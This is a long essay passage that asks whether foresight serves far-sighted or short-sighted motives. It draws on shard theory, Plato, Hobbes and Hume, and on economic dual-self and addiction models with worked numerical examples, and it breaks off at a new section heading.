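# Foresight as a shared capacity: does planning serve whichever motive is active?

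## The argument that far-sighted motives win, and the objection to it

A divided agent is one whose choices come from several motives that can conflict. A motive is anything in the agent that pushes its choices toward some outcome, such as hunger, a craving, a value or a goal. Plato described people this way, and economists, psychologists and AI researchers have since built theories on the same idea. Many of these theories are about which motives come to govern the agent over time. One answer is that far-sighted motives do, because only they can plan. The objection is that planning is a capacity of the whole agent and works for whichever motive is strongest at the moment, including a craving, a fear or a passing goal.

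A woman wants to eat less sugar. In the morning she walks a longer way to work to avoid the sweet shop, because she expects its window would tempt her in. In the evening she craves something sweet anyway. She remembers that the shop closes at six but the petrol station across the river sells chocolate until eleven, and that if she leaves now, she can be back before her sister phones. Both times, she predicts the results of possible actions and chooses a sequence of them. "Planner" here means the capacity to do this. The active motive, meaning the one with most influence on her choice, changed between morning and evening, but her ability to plan did not visibly change.

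### Shards and the dominance argument

Shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, offers a recent and fairly explicit version of the claim that far-sighted motives win. The theory covers humans and artificial agents that learn by reinforcement, a process in which certain events strengthen whatever computations led up to them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The sight activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. After enough of these events, the person has a learned influence toward friendship, which becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard. In another of their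 examples, a baby that has drunk juice tries to get more of it in similar situations.

The dominance argument depends on the difference between shards that are hardly more than reflexes and shards that come close to being agents with goals. In December 2022, Lawrence Chan summarised the theory in nine theses, the fifth of which is that agentic shards will seize power. He defines an agentic shard as one that has a specific goal and shapes behaviour strategically in every context, not only when some trigger is present. A shard for being healthy might steer a person away from the candy store, and a shard for getting work done might steer them away from video games. If the person never enters the store, the candy shard never fires and so is never reinforced. The health shard keeps operating and getting stronger, so its advantage grows each time the person avoids the store. Chan adds that training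 methods which remove superfluous circuits probably speed up this process in many agents.

He illustrates the point with a toy model in which each shard has a score. The probability that the agent follows a given shard is e raised to that shard's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each shard's score. If there are two shards, one for health and one for candy, and their scores are equal, the agent follows each half the time. If the health shard's score then rises by 3, the candy shard's probability falls to about 5 per cent, even though its own score hasn't changed. After a rise of 5, it is below 1 per cent.

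David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a more deliberate version of this, in which agentic shards bypass simpler ones entirely when their ends conflict, and the agent considers how reinforcement would change its own values. For example, someone who dislikes their own egoistic streak turns down a place at the best law school because they expect life there to strengthen it. Most people avoid heroin, although they know how strongly it would activate their reward circuitry, because they can see that little else they care about would survive.

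Chan accepts that, insofar as shard theory is correct, behaviour should become more agentic overall as an agent grows more coherent, but he is not persuaded that this happens through a power grab. Shards could instead merge and reconcile, and he leaves the question open. He also points out that shard theory lacks a precise definition of a shard and a way to find one in a given agent, which makes it hard to check whether one shard has displaced another. A participant in a later forum thread, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, wonders whether the theory describes a lasting arrangement or only an intermediate stage that ends once the agentic shards have taken control. If it is only a stage, an adult who still goes out for chocolate at nine in the evening has not yet completed it.

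### The objection

One can accept everything in this argument about reinforcement and still reject what it assumes about planning. Laid out in steps, the objection is this:

1. To keep away from a context that would trigger a rival motive, an agent has to predict what would happen there and choose its actions accordingly. That is planning.
2. The agent has one planner, which belongs to no motive in particular.
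3. The planner's goal at a given moment depends on which motives are active at that moment.
4. Short-sighted motives, cravings among them, are sometimes the active ones.
5. So the planner sometimes works for short-sighted motives, and the ability to plan cannot by itself explain why far-sighted motives would come to rule.

Far-sighted motives may still win most of the time, but they would need some advantage other than sole use of the planner.

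Reinforcement strengthens the objection somewhat. In Chan's toy model, the candy shard loses ground because its score stays constant, which happens only while the detours work. If the woman plans her way to the petrol station and eats the chocolate one evening, that reinforces both the craving and the planning that served it. If both scores rise at the same rate, the shares do not change. Acting on an appetite also tends to create more chances to reinforce it. Acting on a liking for juice tends to lead to more situations with juice in them, whereas following a rule against killing people does not create more occasions for the rule in this way.

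Shard theorists can hardly reject the premise of a single planner, since it comes from their own theory. In the theory, shards do not by default carry out their own searches. They "bid" to a planner, which means that an active shard affects the planner in ways that have previously made its favoured plans more likely to be chosen. The juice shard may bring up a memory of drinking juice, for example, if doing so has tended to lead to juice. The theory's proponents also guess, without much confidence, that even the most advanced shards lack private world models, or knowledge of the world that one shard could consult relatively independently of the others. *RL training processes create actors, not graders* (RL stands for reinforcement learning) adds a reason to expect all shards, not just far-sighted ones, to work through the planner. A shard steers toward its past reinforcers most effectively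 when it is sensitive to how the agent's choices cause them, so training should favour shards that operate on the agent's predictions.

Turner's sketch of a candy shard is the clearest case. He imagines a few thousand small rules and writes out three of them. One makes the person grab candy that appears in the centre of the visual field. Another makes them salivate if they hear the word while moderately hungry. The third applies when hunger is high, sugar is low and candy looks obtainable, and it calls a "planning API" to set the subgoal of getting candy. An API, or application programming interface, is a standard way for one piece of software to call on another. The phrase suits the objection because it describes planning as a general service, available on request, and the motive requesting it here is a very short-sighted one.

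It is still unclear how far motives share a planner. Udell notes that shards may share their feature detectors (the parts of a network that recognise things such as lollipops) or may each have their own. Fully shared detectors amount to a single world model. Separate ones would give each shard its own picture of the world, which guides behaviour only while that shard is active. Some psychological evidence supports partial separation, since upset people recall the bad things in their lives more easily than happy people do. Separation would count against the premise of a single planner, but it would not support the dominance argument, because a craving with its own knowledge of shops and closing times might, if anything, lead to better evening plans.

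A defender of dominance has a better reply, which is that only the woman's morning concern for health gives her a reason to plan against the other motive. That concern extends to next month, so it gives her a reason to prevent cravings then, whereas her evening craving is only for chocolate tonight and gives her no reason to suppress her future concern for health. She can plan against the craving through commitments, which are steps taken now that limit what she can do later, such as leaving her car keys with her sister.

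This seems right, but the advantage comes from how far ahead a motive looks, and its size depends on how often the far-sighted motive is active and on whether she can undo in the evening what she arranged in the morning. Udell's example of a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding the bar fits this reading better than it fits outright dominance. A coalition of shards keeps him away from anything to do with alcohol until he encounters a cue anyway and the alcohol shard takes over. Foresight delays his next binge, perhaps for a long time, but doesn't end the binges.

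### Reason as a servant

Philosophers described thinking as a tool of desire long before anyone spoke of shards. In the *Republic*, Plato describes a young man whose honour-loving father loses his property and standing. Frightened and poor, the son turns to making money. Plato says he puts appetite and avarice on the throne of his soul and makes reason their slave, free to calculate only how to turn a little money into more. This motive controls his planning for years. He is thrifty, holds his other appetites down by force and fear, and won't spend money competing for public honours because he is afraid of waking his own spendthrift desires. The dominance argument would lead us to expect a far-sighted motive to avoid triggers in this way, but the motive that rules this man is an appetite.

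Scholars disagree about which part of such a soul does the thinking. Johnstone (2020), in *Plato on the Enslavement of Reason*, argues that the man's reason stays active and still gives rise to his desire to do what is best, but appetite now determines what counts as best. On a rival reading, appetite has its own conception of the good, works out means to ends and can delay gratification for a later goal. Johnstone objects that this would duplicate all the powers of a person within each part of the soul, and that appetite would have some use for the reason it has enslaved, as masters usually do for their slaves. This is recognisably the dispute over whether each motive has its own planner or all motives share one. Johnstone also distinguishes rule that shapes a person's values over time from victory in one particular conflict, and the woman's craving rules her tonight only in the second sense.

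In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes wrote that "the thoughts are to the desires, as scouts, and spies", which go out to find a way to whatever the person wants. He concluded that all the mind's steadiness and quickness come from desire, so people with weak passions are dull, and people with passions for everything alike are giddy and distracted. He speaks of madness only when a passion is far stronger than is ordinary. If Hobbes is right, a craving should sharpen the search for ways to satisfy it, at least up to a point.

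The best-known version is Hume's, in the section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* titled *Of the influencing motives of the will*. The prospect of pleasure or pain from some object, he argues, produces a desire or an aversion. Reasoning then discovers the object's causes and effects, and the desire spreads to the causes as means. Reasoning directs the impulse but does not produce it. Reason alone can therefore neither move a person nor hold one back, and Hume calls it "the slave of the passions". He thinks that when people speak of reason resisting passion, they are usually describing a conflict between a calm passion, such as the general appetite for good, and a violent one, such as fear of an immediate threat. Strength of mind, for Hume, is the prevalence of the calm passions over the violent, but nobody has it all the time. Which side prevails depends on the person's general character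 or present disposition. Hume gives no reason to think that the calm passions must win in the end, and nothing in reasoning, as he describes it, could ensure that they do.

### What a strong motive might do to planning

The dominance argument is appealing partly because it conflates two meanings of "far-sighted". A motive can have a long horizon, meaning that it concerns outcomes far in the future, or a plan can be long, meaning that it has many steps. A person who wants a drug tonight has a horizon of a few hours but may need ten steps to get it, including borrowing money, phoning around and inventing a reason to leave the house. Someone who cares about retirement looks decades ahead but may only have to sign a form. Planner-doer models in economics assign the long horizon and the ability to plan to the same part of the person, which makes the difference easy to miss. Plato's miser shows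 that an appetite can also have a long horizon.

If a short-sighted motive can use the planner, one possible result is capture, in which the active motive sets the planner's goal and the planner works at full strength for it. The woman's evening plan for getting chocolate would then be as competent as her morning plan, and her concern about sugar would not affect it. An experimenter who suspects capture should look for planning that is just as skilled but has a completely different goal. The woman might still mispredict her own future wants, since people tend to expect those wants to resemble their present ones, a tendency that economists call projection bias.

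Alternatively, a strong motive such as her craving may weaken planning, reducing its amount or quality, so that she sets off for the shop that closed at six. The evidence for weakening would be more mistakes, fewer options considered or shorter plans, and these have to show up in planning that serves the craving itself. If a hungry person does badly at a puzzle unrelated to food, hunger may have impaired their ability to plan, or they may be busy planning dinner, and we can't tell which from the score.

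Pooling is the possibility hardest to reconcile with the objection, because it contradicts the premise that the planner's goal depends on what is active now. The planner instead serves all motives at once, including inactive ones, and gives each some weight. Thane Ruthenis has proposed a version of shard theory along these lines, in which the planner looks for the plan p with the highest weighted sum of all the shards' preferences, w₁v₁(p) + w₂v₂(p) + …. Each v measures how well the plan suits one shard, and each w is that shard's weight. Ruthenis leaves open how a brain might do this. The planner could be a separate mechanism that proposes steps, has the shards vote on them, and learns over time to propose steps that pass. It could also be a bloc of advanced shards that specialise in planning, or something in between.

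Ruthenis argues for such a planner because people can change their conduct faster and more thoroughly than a contest between triggered shards would seem to allow. An argument can lead someone to drop an old habit within a day. A person trapped in a totalitarian state could work out which values the authorities want to see and display only those. These cases show that a planner can override strong shards. They are weaker evidence that it weighs all shards at once, since someone who feigns loyalty may be serving one very active motive, the wish to stay alive.

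When written as a sum, capture is the extreme case of pooling in which the active motive has a weight of 1 and every other motive a weight of 0. The truth could easily lie between the two, in which case we would need to measure how far a motive's weight drops when it is inactive. The evening trip is weak evidence of pooling, because the plan leaves time for the sister's phone call but she gave up nothing to keep that appointment. Stronger evidence would be a case in which she could get chocolate only by missing the call, and gave up the chocolate even though her craving had not weakened.

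Finally there is bypass, in which a motive produces action through habit or reflex, without the planner. For example, she reaches into the biscuit tin before she has thought about biscuits. Bypass can exist alongside any of the others. Ruthenis accepts that people sometimes run on autopilot, and Turner's candy shard contains both a rule for grabbing and a rule that calls on the planner.

Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on the current value of its expected result, and habitual if a cue triggers it regardless of that value. The standard way to tell them apart is the devaluation test. A rat learns to press a lever for a certain food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food less appealing to the rat, by letting it eat its fill or by following the food with something that causes nausea. Afterwards the rat has access to the lever again, but no food comes.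 If food did come, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and a drop in pressing wouldn't show what it had expected beforehand. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with the food's current value. If it presses as much as before, it is probably acting from habit, provided that it really has gone off the food, which the experimenter can check by offering some for free.

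A fall in pressing does not show that the rat could manage a ten-step plan. The test also cannot separate capture from pooling, because the planner responds to the value of the food in both cases. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the value of something irrelevant to the active motive and see whether the plan changes.

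## Formal models of who gets to plan

Since the 1970s, economists have built mathematical models of divided agents, usually to explain why people save too little or can't give up smoking. To write such a model, an economist has to specify which part of the agent has foresight. Most of the models give foresight to only one part, so they assume much of what the dominance argument is meant to prove. We can test how much depends on that assumption by giving the other part foresight too and checking which results still hold.

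### A planner and its doers

Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, treated a person as a small organisation with one manager and many short-lived employees. (The published article followed in 1981.) Each period of life has its own "doer", who gets satisfaction Z from what the person consumes in that period and cares about nothing else. The planner consumes nothing, and its utility depends on the satisfaction of every doer:

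V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), where T is the last period of life.

A doer left alone would spend all the money within reach. The planner can change what the doer wants, for instance through guilt, which reduces the doer's satisfaction. It can also limit what the doer can reach, as a pension scheme does. Thaler and Shefrin added these controls to an older model by Robert Strotz and analysed them using agency theory, the part of economics that deals with getting employees to act in an owner's interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) also described a myopic doer and a farsighted planner when it explained Thaler's Nobel prize.

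The effect of the doer's myopia depends on the length of a period. If a period is a whole evening, the woman who wants chocolate gets it within the same period, so a doer can want the trip to the petrol station. But something still has to work out that the station is open, and the model doesn't specify what. If a period is one minute, no doer would set out, because putting on her shoes gives her nothing within that minute. A completely myopic motive cannot prompt the first step of a plan whose reward comes at the tenth. If people do make such trips, either the planner serves the craving or the craving is less myopic than a doer.

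A doer that could plan but still had a one-period horizon could get around controls already in place, for example by borrowing against the pension today. It would have no interest in later doers, so it would not resist controls on them unless its horizon were also longer.

### Self-control at a price

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, made the cost of control precise. Their agent has one patient long-run self and a sequence of short-run selves, each of which lasts for one period. All of them get the same enjoyment from a given outcome today and differ only in how they regard the future, which the short-run selves ignore completely. In each period, the long-run self first chooses how far to alter the short-run self's preferences, and the short-run self then acts on the result. In the simplest version, the cost of getting it to take action a is

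C(a) = γ × [u(best available action) − u(a)],

where u is immediate utility and γ is the price of self-control. The long-run self maximises the discounted sum of u(a) − C(a) over all periods.

In a simple savings problem, a person divides their wealth each period between spending and saving, and their utility is the logarithm of what they spend. If δ is the weight the long-run self gives to the next period relative to this one, the best share of wealth to save is δ / [1 + γ(1 − δ)]. With δ = 0.95 and no cost of self-control (γ = 0), the person spends 5 per cent of their wealth each period. With γ = 2, they spend almost 14 per cent. The long-run self foresees exactly how the extra spending will affect later wealth but allows it, because the utility lost to further self-control would outweigh the gain from saving more.

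Committing in advance, by contrast, takes almost no self-control. Fudenberg and Levine imagine a person who visits a bank and then a nightclub. There is nothing to consume at the bank, so the short-run self there doesn't care how much cash the person withdraws, and the long-run self takes out the right amount for the evening. The same indifference explains why someone might choose two units of consumption in period 3 over one in period 2, yet take one unit now over two in the next period.

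This result depends on the short-run self's myopia. At the bank, a self that could foresee the nightclub would want more cash.

The model also connects self-control to mental effort. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an experiment in which Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts on the table, 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits chose cake, against 41 per cent of those remembering two. With photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent. Fudenberg and Levine treat the long-run self as the part that does the cognitive work, so a memory task raises its cost of control. Their later paper, *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, relates such findings to the hypothesis that self-control and some other mental activities draw on related resources. Nobody had to plan to get the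 cake, however, so the experiment does not show whether planning belongs to the long-run self. If getting the cake had required planning, remembering seven digits might have made it harder to get as well as harder to refuse.

A related model replaces the two selves with two processes. In Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2007), in *The Heat of the Moment*, affect, which covers emotions and drives such as hunger, comes into play first, and deliberation then modifies its effect through willpower. Short-term outcomes mostly drive affect, while deliberation considers both short-term and long-term ones. Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein (2015), in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation*, developed the idea further and applied it to choices over time, risky decisions and concern for others. Deliberation chooses the option x that maximises

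U(x) − h × [M(x*) − M(x)].

U is how well the option serves the person's broader goals, M is its affective value, and x* is the option the person would choose on affect alone. The bracketed term is the affective value the person forgoes, and h is the effort of will needed to forgo each unit of it, which rises when willpower is low or the mind is busy.

Since M(x*) is the same whatever the person chooses, maximising this expression is equivalent to maximising U(x) + h × M(x). This is pooling, with h as the weight on affect. Suppose staying at home has a U of 10 and an M of 0, and going out for chocolate has a U of 6 and an M of 3. At h = 1, staying scores 10 and going scores 9. At h = 2, staying still scores 10, but going scores 12. Deliberation, the model's far-sighted process, compares the options, so at h = 2 it selects going out and ends up planning for the craving, in line with the objection.

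More foresight would not always make affect a worse influence. Fear of next month's examination, for example, can keep a student studying. Affect can also be unselfish. In a model by the economist Pennesi, a cue gives more decision weight to a "hot" self. In one example, a picture of a starving child arouses a more altruistic self and leads to a donation.

### Foresight for the tempted self

Fudenberg and Levine's *Timing and Self-Control* (2012) drops the assumption that the short-run self is completely myopic, because when that self lives for exactly one period, the model's predictions depend too much on how long a period is. In the new model, the long-run self discounts each further period by δ, and a "shorter-run" self discounts it by δμ, where 0 ≤ μ < 1. If μ is 0, the shorter-run self is completely myopic again.

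Control now costs something whenever an action reduces what the shorter-run self could hope to get, including in later periods. Let Γ be the price of control. A decision today to give up one unit of utility in every period from period N onwards costs

Γ × (δμ)^(N−1).

When μ = 0, this is zero for any sacrifice that starts after the current period, as at the bank. When δ = 0.95 and μ = 0.5, it is 23 per cent of Γ for a sacrifice that starts in the third period and 2 per cent for one that starts in the sixth. The far-sighted part can still make distant commitments with little loss, but the loss is larger for near ones.

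In one of their examples, a temptation gives one unit of utility for one unit of time, then takes away one unit of utility per unit of time for ever. The long-run self gives an outcome two-thirds as much weight if it comes one unit of time later. If the shorter-run self gives the delayed outcome about 3 per cent as much weight, the long-run self loses 0.09 by ruling out the temptation in advance and 0.22 by giving in when it arrives, so the person commits. If the shorter-run self gives it about 25 per cent, ruling out the temptation loses 0.37, which is more than giving in loses, so the person leaves the option open and later gives in. Above 50 per cent, the shorter-run self no longer wants the temptation either, and the conflict disappears. A motive with moderate foresight is therefore harder to commit against than one with almost none, while a motive with a lot of foresight may not need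 controlling.

In this model, the shorter-run self considers future payoffs, but Fudenberg and Levine interpret it as strategically naive because it predicts those payoffs as if nobody will ever use self-control again. It can make commitment harder today, but it does not look for ways around commitments that the long-run self will make tomorrow. An opponent with the whole person's ability to plan would do both.

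### The hot mode

In the models discussed so far, the far-sighted part is always present, though obeying it sometimes takes too much effort. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004), it sometimes loses control entirely. The theory rests on three premises: drug use by addicts is often a mistake, experience with a drug makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and they understand this and try to manage it.

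Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, an earlier version, sets out the mechanics. The person starts every period in a cold mode and picks a way of spending it: exposure (a party where the drug is available), avoidance (an evening at home) or residential rehabilitation. Cues may then trigger a hot mode, with a probability p that depends on the activity and on the history of use. In the hot mode, the person always tries to use the drug. In the cold mode, they consider every option and forecast every consequence, including the chance of becoming hot. If s measures past use, the value of an activity to someone who means to abstain is

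u + p × b + (1 − p) × δV(s − 1) + p × δV(s + 1).

Here u is the immediate payoff from the activity without the drug, b is the extra payoff from using, and V(s) is the value of starting the next period with history s. Avoidance means accepting a lower u in return for a lower p. In the cold mode, the best plan can also be to go to the party and use deliberately, if the extra future harm is small enough.

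In this model, a person in the hot mode makes no plans and has little chance to. Every period begins in the cold mode, so the person never chooses the next activity during a craving. Rehabilitation makes the drug unavailable for the rest of the period, so the probability of a craving in the clinic, p, drops out of the equations. Suppose instead that a person in the hot mode can plan a way out of the clinic and succeeds with probability q. The chance of using the drug during the stay is then p × q. If cravings occur in 40 per cent of stays and the person gets out in half of those, one stay in five ends in drug use. The person in the cold mode would have to consider this risk when deciding whether the clinic was worth its price.

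Bernheim and Rangel do not specify what happens in the mind during the hot mode. They suggest that attention might narrow to options that involve the drug, or that the person might ignore every consequence except the high. Either could be bypass, and some of the research they cite describes drug use as fast, effortless and unintended. The equations would also fit capture, in which the person still plans but considers only ways to get the drug. They also quote an account of an addict who, overwhelmed by craving, rushed out to find heroin although he knew that it was disastrous. Finding heroin usually takes more than a reflex, so he was probably still planning.

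*Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* extends the theory by giving foresight some role during the struggle with craving. It adds an implicit appraisal, based on past experience and expected future consequences, that strengthens cognitive control against the pull of the drug. Foresight in that model still works only against use. In a symmetrical version, foresight could also help a person satisfy the craving, for example by predicting which friend will have money on Friday.

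### Rival interests with the same abilities

The psychiatrist George Ainslie rejects the division of a person into a part that sees ahead and a part that doesn't. Ainslie (2005), in *Emotion as Motivated Behavior*, illustrates his alternative with a calliope, a steam organ. Each whistle stands for a source of reward, such as anger, laughter, grief or some ordinary action. A demon at the keyboard always chooses the option with the greatest expected loudness multiplied by duration, discounted hyperbolically to the present. The demon has "whatever estimating ability the whole individual has", and there is no second demon for cravings. An interest, in his theory, is the set of behaviours that a particular reward has shaped, and an interest in chocolate can use the same intelligence as an interest in health.

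Hyperbolic discounting explains how short-range interests sometimes win. A common form of it is

value = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. As an illustration with invented numbers, let k be 1 per day, and let the woman choose between chocolate worth 40 and a health benefit worth 100 that arrives two days after the chocolate would. Ten days in advance, the chocolate is worth 40/11 = 3.6 and the benefit 100/13 = 7.7, so she prefers the benefit. When the chocolate is available immediately, it is worth 40 and the benefit is worth 33. Her preference reverses about eight hours beforehand, without any change in her ability to predict what will happen.

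Ainslie's account of willpower starts from her expectation that she will face this choice again. If she takes tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do on later nights, she is in effect choosing between a series of chocolates and a series of health benefits. If the choice comes up four times, ten days apart, the four chocolates are together worth 46.8 and the four health benefits 48.4, so a person who would give in on a single night holds out. This is a personal rule. It requires no far-sighted planner above the competing interests, but it works only if she believes that tonight counts as a test of the rule.

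She can satisfy the short-range interest without giving up the rule if she finds a reason why tonight is different, such as a birthday, a terrible day at work or the last evening before the diet starts. If she can eat the chocolate tonight and still expect to keep the rule on the other three occasions, the series is worth 55.1, more than either consistent policy. The most attractive plan at that moment is therefore to make an exception. Finding a convincing one takes some skill, so a better reasoner may be better at making both rules and excuses.

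We should not put too much weight on self-prediction alone. Experiments by Kirby and Guastello, which Fudenberg and Levine discuss, found that people became more patient when several choices were linked. The effect was much smaller when the experimenters only suggested that today's choice indicated later ones, and Fudenberg and Levine suspect that the wording of the suggestion may have produced part of it. Still, of all these theories, Ainslie's comes closest to the objection's picture of a single planner. His model is also a form of pooling. The demon compares all rewards, each discounted by its delay, so an inactive interest still counts, but often too little.

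### Scores that need not drift apart

The balance between motives can also change as an agent learns. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, continued drug use strengthens the brain's association between cues and the high, so the hot mode becomes more likely. In Chan's toy model of two shards, reinforcement can strengthen either one. Decisions split evenly when the shards' scores are equal. The weaker shard's share (the candy shard's, say) falls to about 12 per cent when the scores differ by 2 and about 2 per cent when they differ by 4.

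Suppose the health and candy shards start with equal scores, and the health shard's score rises by 0.1 a week. If the candy shard's score doesn't change, the gap reaches 2 after twenty weeks and 4 after forty. If the candy shard also uses planning to get reinforced and gains 0.05 a week, the gap after forty weeks is only 2, so the candy shard still determines about one choice in eight. If it gains 0.1 a week, the scores stay equal.

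Fixed weekly gains are a simplification, because a shard presumably gets more reinforcement when it decides more often. If each shard's gain is proportional to its share of decisions, whichever shard starts ahead, possibly the candy shard, will pull further ahead. If a decision for candy also brings twice as much reinforcement as a decision for health, the health shard must make more than two-thirds of the decisions for its lead to grow. These calculations don't include how far into the future a shard looks. Foresight helps only by affecting which shard is active and reinforced, and both shards can benefit from that if both can plan.

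### Two states that plan against each other

A simpler example, also with invented numbers, leaves out learning and looks only at time. An agent is either cold or hot. In each period, a cold agent becomes hot with probability a, and a hot agent becomes cold with probability e. In the long run, as many periods must bring a change from cold to hot as from hot to cold. If H is the share of time spent hot, then (1 − H) × a = H × e, which gives

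H = a / (a + e).

If a is 0.1 and e is 0.4, the agent is in the hot state 20 per cent of the time. In the cold state it can plan to avoid triggers, as the woman does when she takes the longer way to work. In the hot state it can plan to prolong the episode, by ordering another bottle or avoiding people who would persuade it to stop.

| Who plans effectively | a | e | Share of time hot |
|---|---|---|---|
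| Neither state | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Cold state only | 0.05 | 0.40 | 11% |
| Hot state only | 0.10 | 0.20 | 33% |
| Both states | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |

The dominance argument describes the second row. If the hot state has the same planner and uses it as effectively, the fourth row applies, and the agent spends the same share of time in the hot state as it would with no planning. But cold spells lengthen from an average of 10 periods to 20, and hot episodes from 2.5 to 5, so the agent has fewer but longer binges.

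A defender of far-sighted motives can reply that even if both states have the same planner, the cold state gets more use of it because it lasts longer. Suppose that a plan works only if the motive behind it stays active for five more periods. With the original numbers, a cold-state plan survives with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and a hot-state plan with probability 0.6⁵, or 8 per cent. This advantage is separate from having a long horizon, because it would hold even if both motives gave equal weight to next year, provided that one of them tended to disappear after a few periods.

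This seems to me the best reply for the dominance side, but it applies mainly to long plans. A plan that needs only one more period survives 90 per cent of the time in the cold state and 60 per cent in the hot state, a much smaller difference than for long plans. The trip to the petrol station takes perhaps half an hour, and many cravings last that long. Some hot-state plans also need no further support once the agent has acted on them. A delivery order, for example, arrives whether or not the craving is still there. The agent can resume other plans when the craving returns, if it remembers them. And if planning in the hot state halves e, five-period plans made in that state survive with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so planning can provide some of the persistence it needs.

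Partial success is probably more realistic. If cold planning halves a, and hot planning lowers e by only a fifth, to 0.32, the agent is hot 14 per cent of the time. That is worse than the 11 per cent it could expect if it could not plan while hot, but better than the 20 per cent it started with. The agent spends less time hot overall because the far-sighted plans it makes while cold have longer to work.

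### Commitments and how to undo them

While cold, the agent can plan to reduce the damage of becoming hot instead of trying to stay cold, as when the woman leaves her car keys with her sister. In the two-state example with the original numbers, an irreversible commitment would reduce indulgence from 20 per cent of the time to zero, though cravings would be just as frequent.

Suppose the agent can also plan, while hot, to undo the commitment. If each hot period brings an even chance of success, and the commitment then stays broken until the episode ends, it blocks indulgence in an average of only 0.7 of the 2.5 periods in an episode. The agent indulges about 14 per cent of the time. If the commitment takes five full hot periods to undo, indulgence falls to 1.6 per cent of the time, because only 8 per cent of hot periods come late enough in an episode. But if the agent can also halve e while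 hot, it is hot more often and for longer, and the same commitment leaves indulgence at 11 per cent. Delay protects a commitment only when it lasts longer than the motive to break it. Leaving the keys with the sister may therefore help a great deal if she will return them only in the morning, but it does not help much if she will return them on request.

The economics of temptation gives another reason to prefer commitments that are slow to undo. Fudenberg and Levine compare a temptation that the agent can refuse once and for all with one that remains in the next period, like a bottle of wine in the house. Refusing the bottle forever involves a smaller loss of utility in each period, but the total loss is (1 − δμ)/(1 − δ) times the loss from a one-off refusal. With δ = 0.95 and μ = 0.5, it is 10.5 times as large. A commitment that the agent can cancel at any moment turns a temptation that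 could be refused once into one that the agent has to keep refusing.

A cash machine at a nightclub can undo a person's decision to ration their money at the bank. In Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model, someone who knows that the machine has a $300 limit brings $300 less, which works if they meant to bring at least $300. If they meant to bring $100, they could arrive with nothing and still overspend, so they need self-control even though they anticipated the machine.

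Smokers face a similar problem when they try to limit their smoking by buying single packs, although cartons are cheaper. When they run out, they can undo this commitment by walking to the shop. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a law allowing cigarette shops to open only on the first day of each month might make some of these smokers smoke more, because they would stock up on cartons and then have them in the house. People can also make commitments while in a hot state. One short trip to buy a carton during a craving puts cigarettes within reach for weeks.

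People can use medicines to make commitments that are harder to reverse. Disulfiram disrupts how the liver breaks down alcohol, so for some time after a dose, drinking makes the person ill. Bernheim and Rangel list it among the ways addicts bind themselves in advance. Someone who craves a drink in the evening cannot undo that morning's dose, however well they plan. The craving can only lead them to skip the next dose, and only if it lasts until the next morning or returns when that dose is due.

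## Choices about the future made in hot and cold states

An evening craving for a drink can make someone skip the next morning's disulfiram only if the craving affects decisions about the next morning. To test how far this influence extends, psychologists have asked people who were hungry, in pain or craving a drug to choose things for later, and compared those choices with ones made in calmer moments. Hunger, pain and craving are visceral states, which are bodily or emotional conditions that change what a person wants now. A person in a strong visceral state is in a hot state, and a person free of one is in a cold state.

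If a craving controlled a person's planning and extended to later rewards, it would govern choices about next week as well as tonight. A craving that has little effect on choices about next week could still control planning for tonight, because it may be only for immediate rewards.

### How far hunger reaches

Loewenstein (1996) argued in *Out of Control* that strong visceral states lead people to act against their own interests, often while fully aware that they are doing so. Mild states do little harm. For example, a slightly sleepy person leaves work early, which may be sensible. At intermediate intensities, people become impulsive and start trying to control themselves. At the highest intensities, they barely make decisions at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

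Loewenstein says that as a state intensifies, a person's attention narrows in three ways. Goods unrelated to the state lose their value. Cocaine users on a binge, for example, report that food, sleep, money and the people they love stop mattering. The person also becomes more selfish, which is why interrogators who starve prisoners or keep them awake can get them to betray friends. Finally, the person focuses more on the present.

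Loewenstein puts two limits on the shortened view of time in hot states. It applies only to the good that the state is about, and only to trade-offs between now and later. A hungry person is likely to take a small meal now over a better one tomorrow. But he suggests that the same person would choose between money now and money later much as anyone else would, provided the money couldn't buy food. They might also choose normally between food tomorrow and food the day after. On this account, hunger distorts choices about eating now but doesn't capture most of a person's planning.

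Loewenstein summarises the theory in seven propositions, which he calls tentative. One is that greater hunger makes people favour eating now, even if they will be equally hungry later. Suppose someone who is slightly hungry both today and tomorrow is indifferent between one slice of pizza today and two tomorrow. If they are very hungry on both days, they will want the slice today. Another is that present visceral states have only a "mild effect" on decisions for the future. His examples are people who buy too much food when they shop hungry, and people who feel ill and cancel appointments for later in the week, then recover the next day.

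Loewenstein also observes that acting on one short-sighted impulse does not make it easier to act on the next. People who sleep in rarely disable the alarm so that they can sleep in the next day too, but when wide awake, the same people may well decide to keep the clock away from the bed every night. He concludes that short-sighted behavior comes from a series of visceral states rather than a short-sighted self with its own plans, while a person's view of their own interests is much more constant. If he is right, plans made in cold states can build on each other over months and plans made in hot states can't, which would give far-sighted motives an advantage. However, the observation is casual, and sleepiness may be a poor guide to other states. For example, a smoker who buys a carton during a craving does make next week's craving easier to satisfy, whether or not they intend to.

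### A snack for next week

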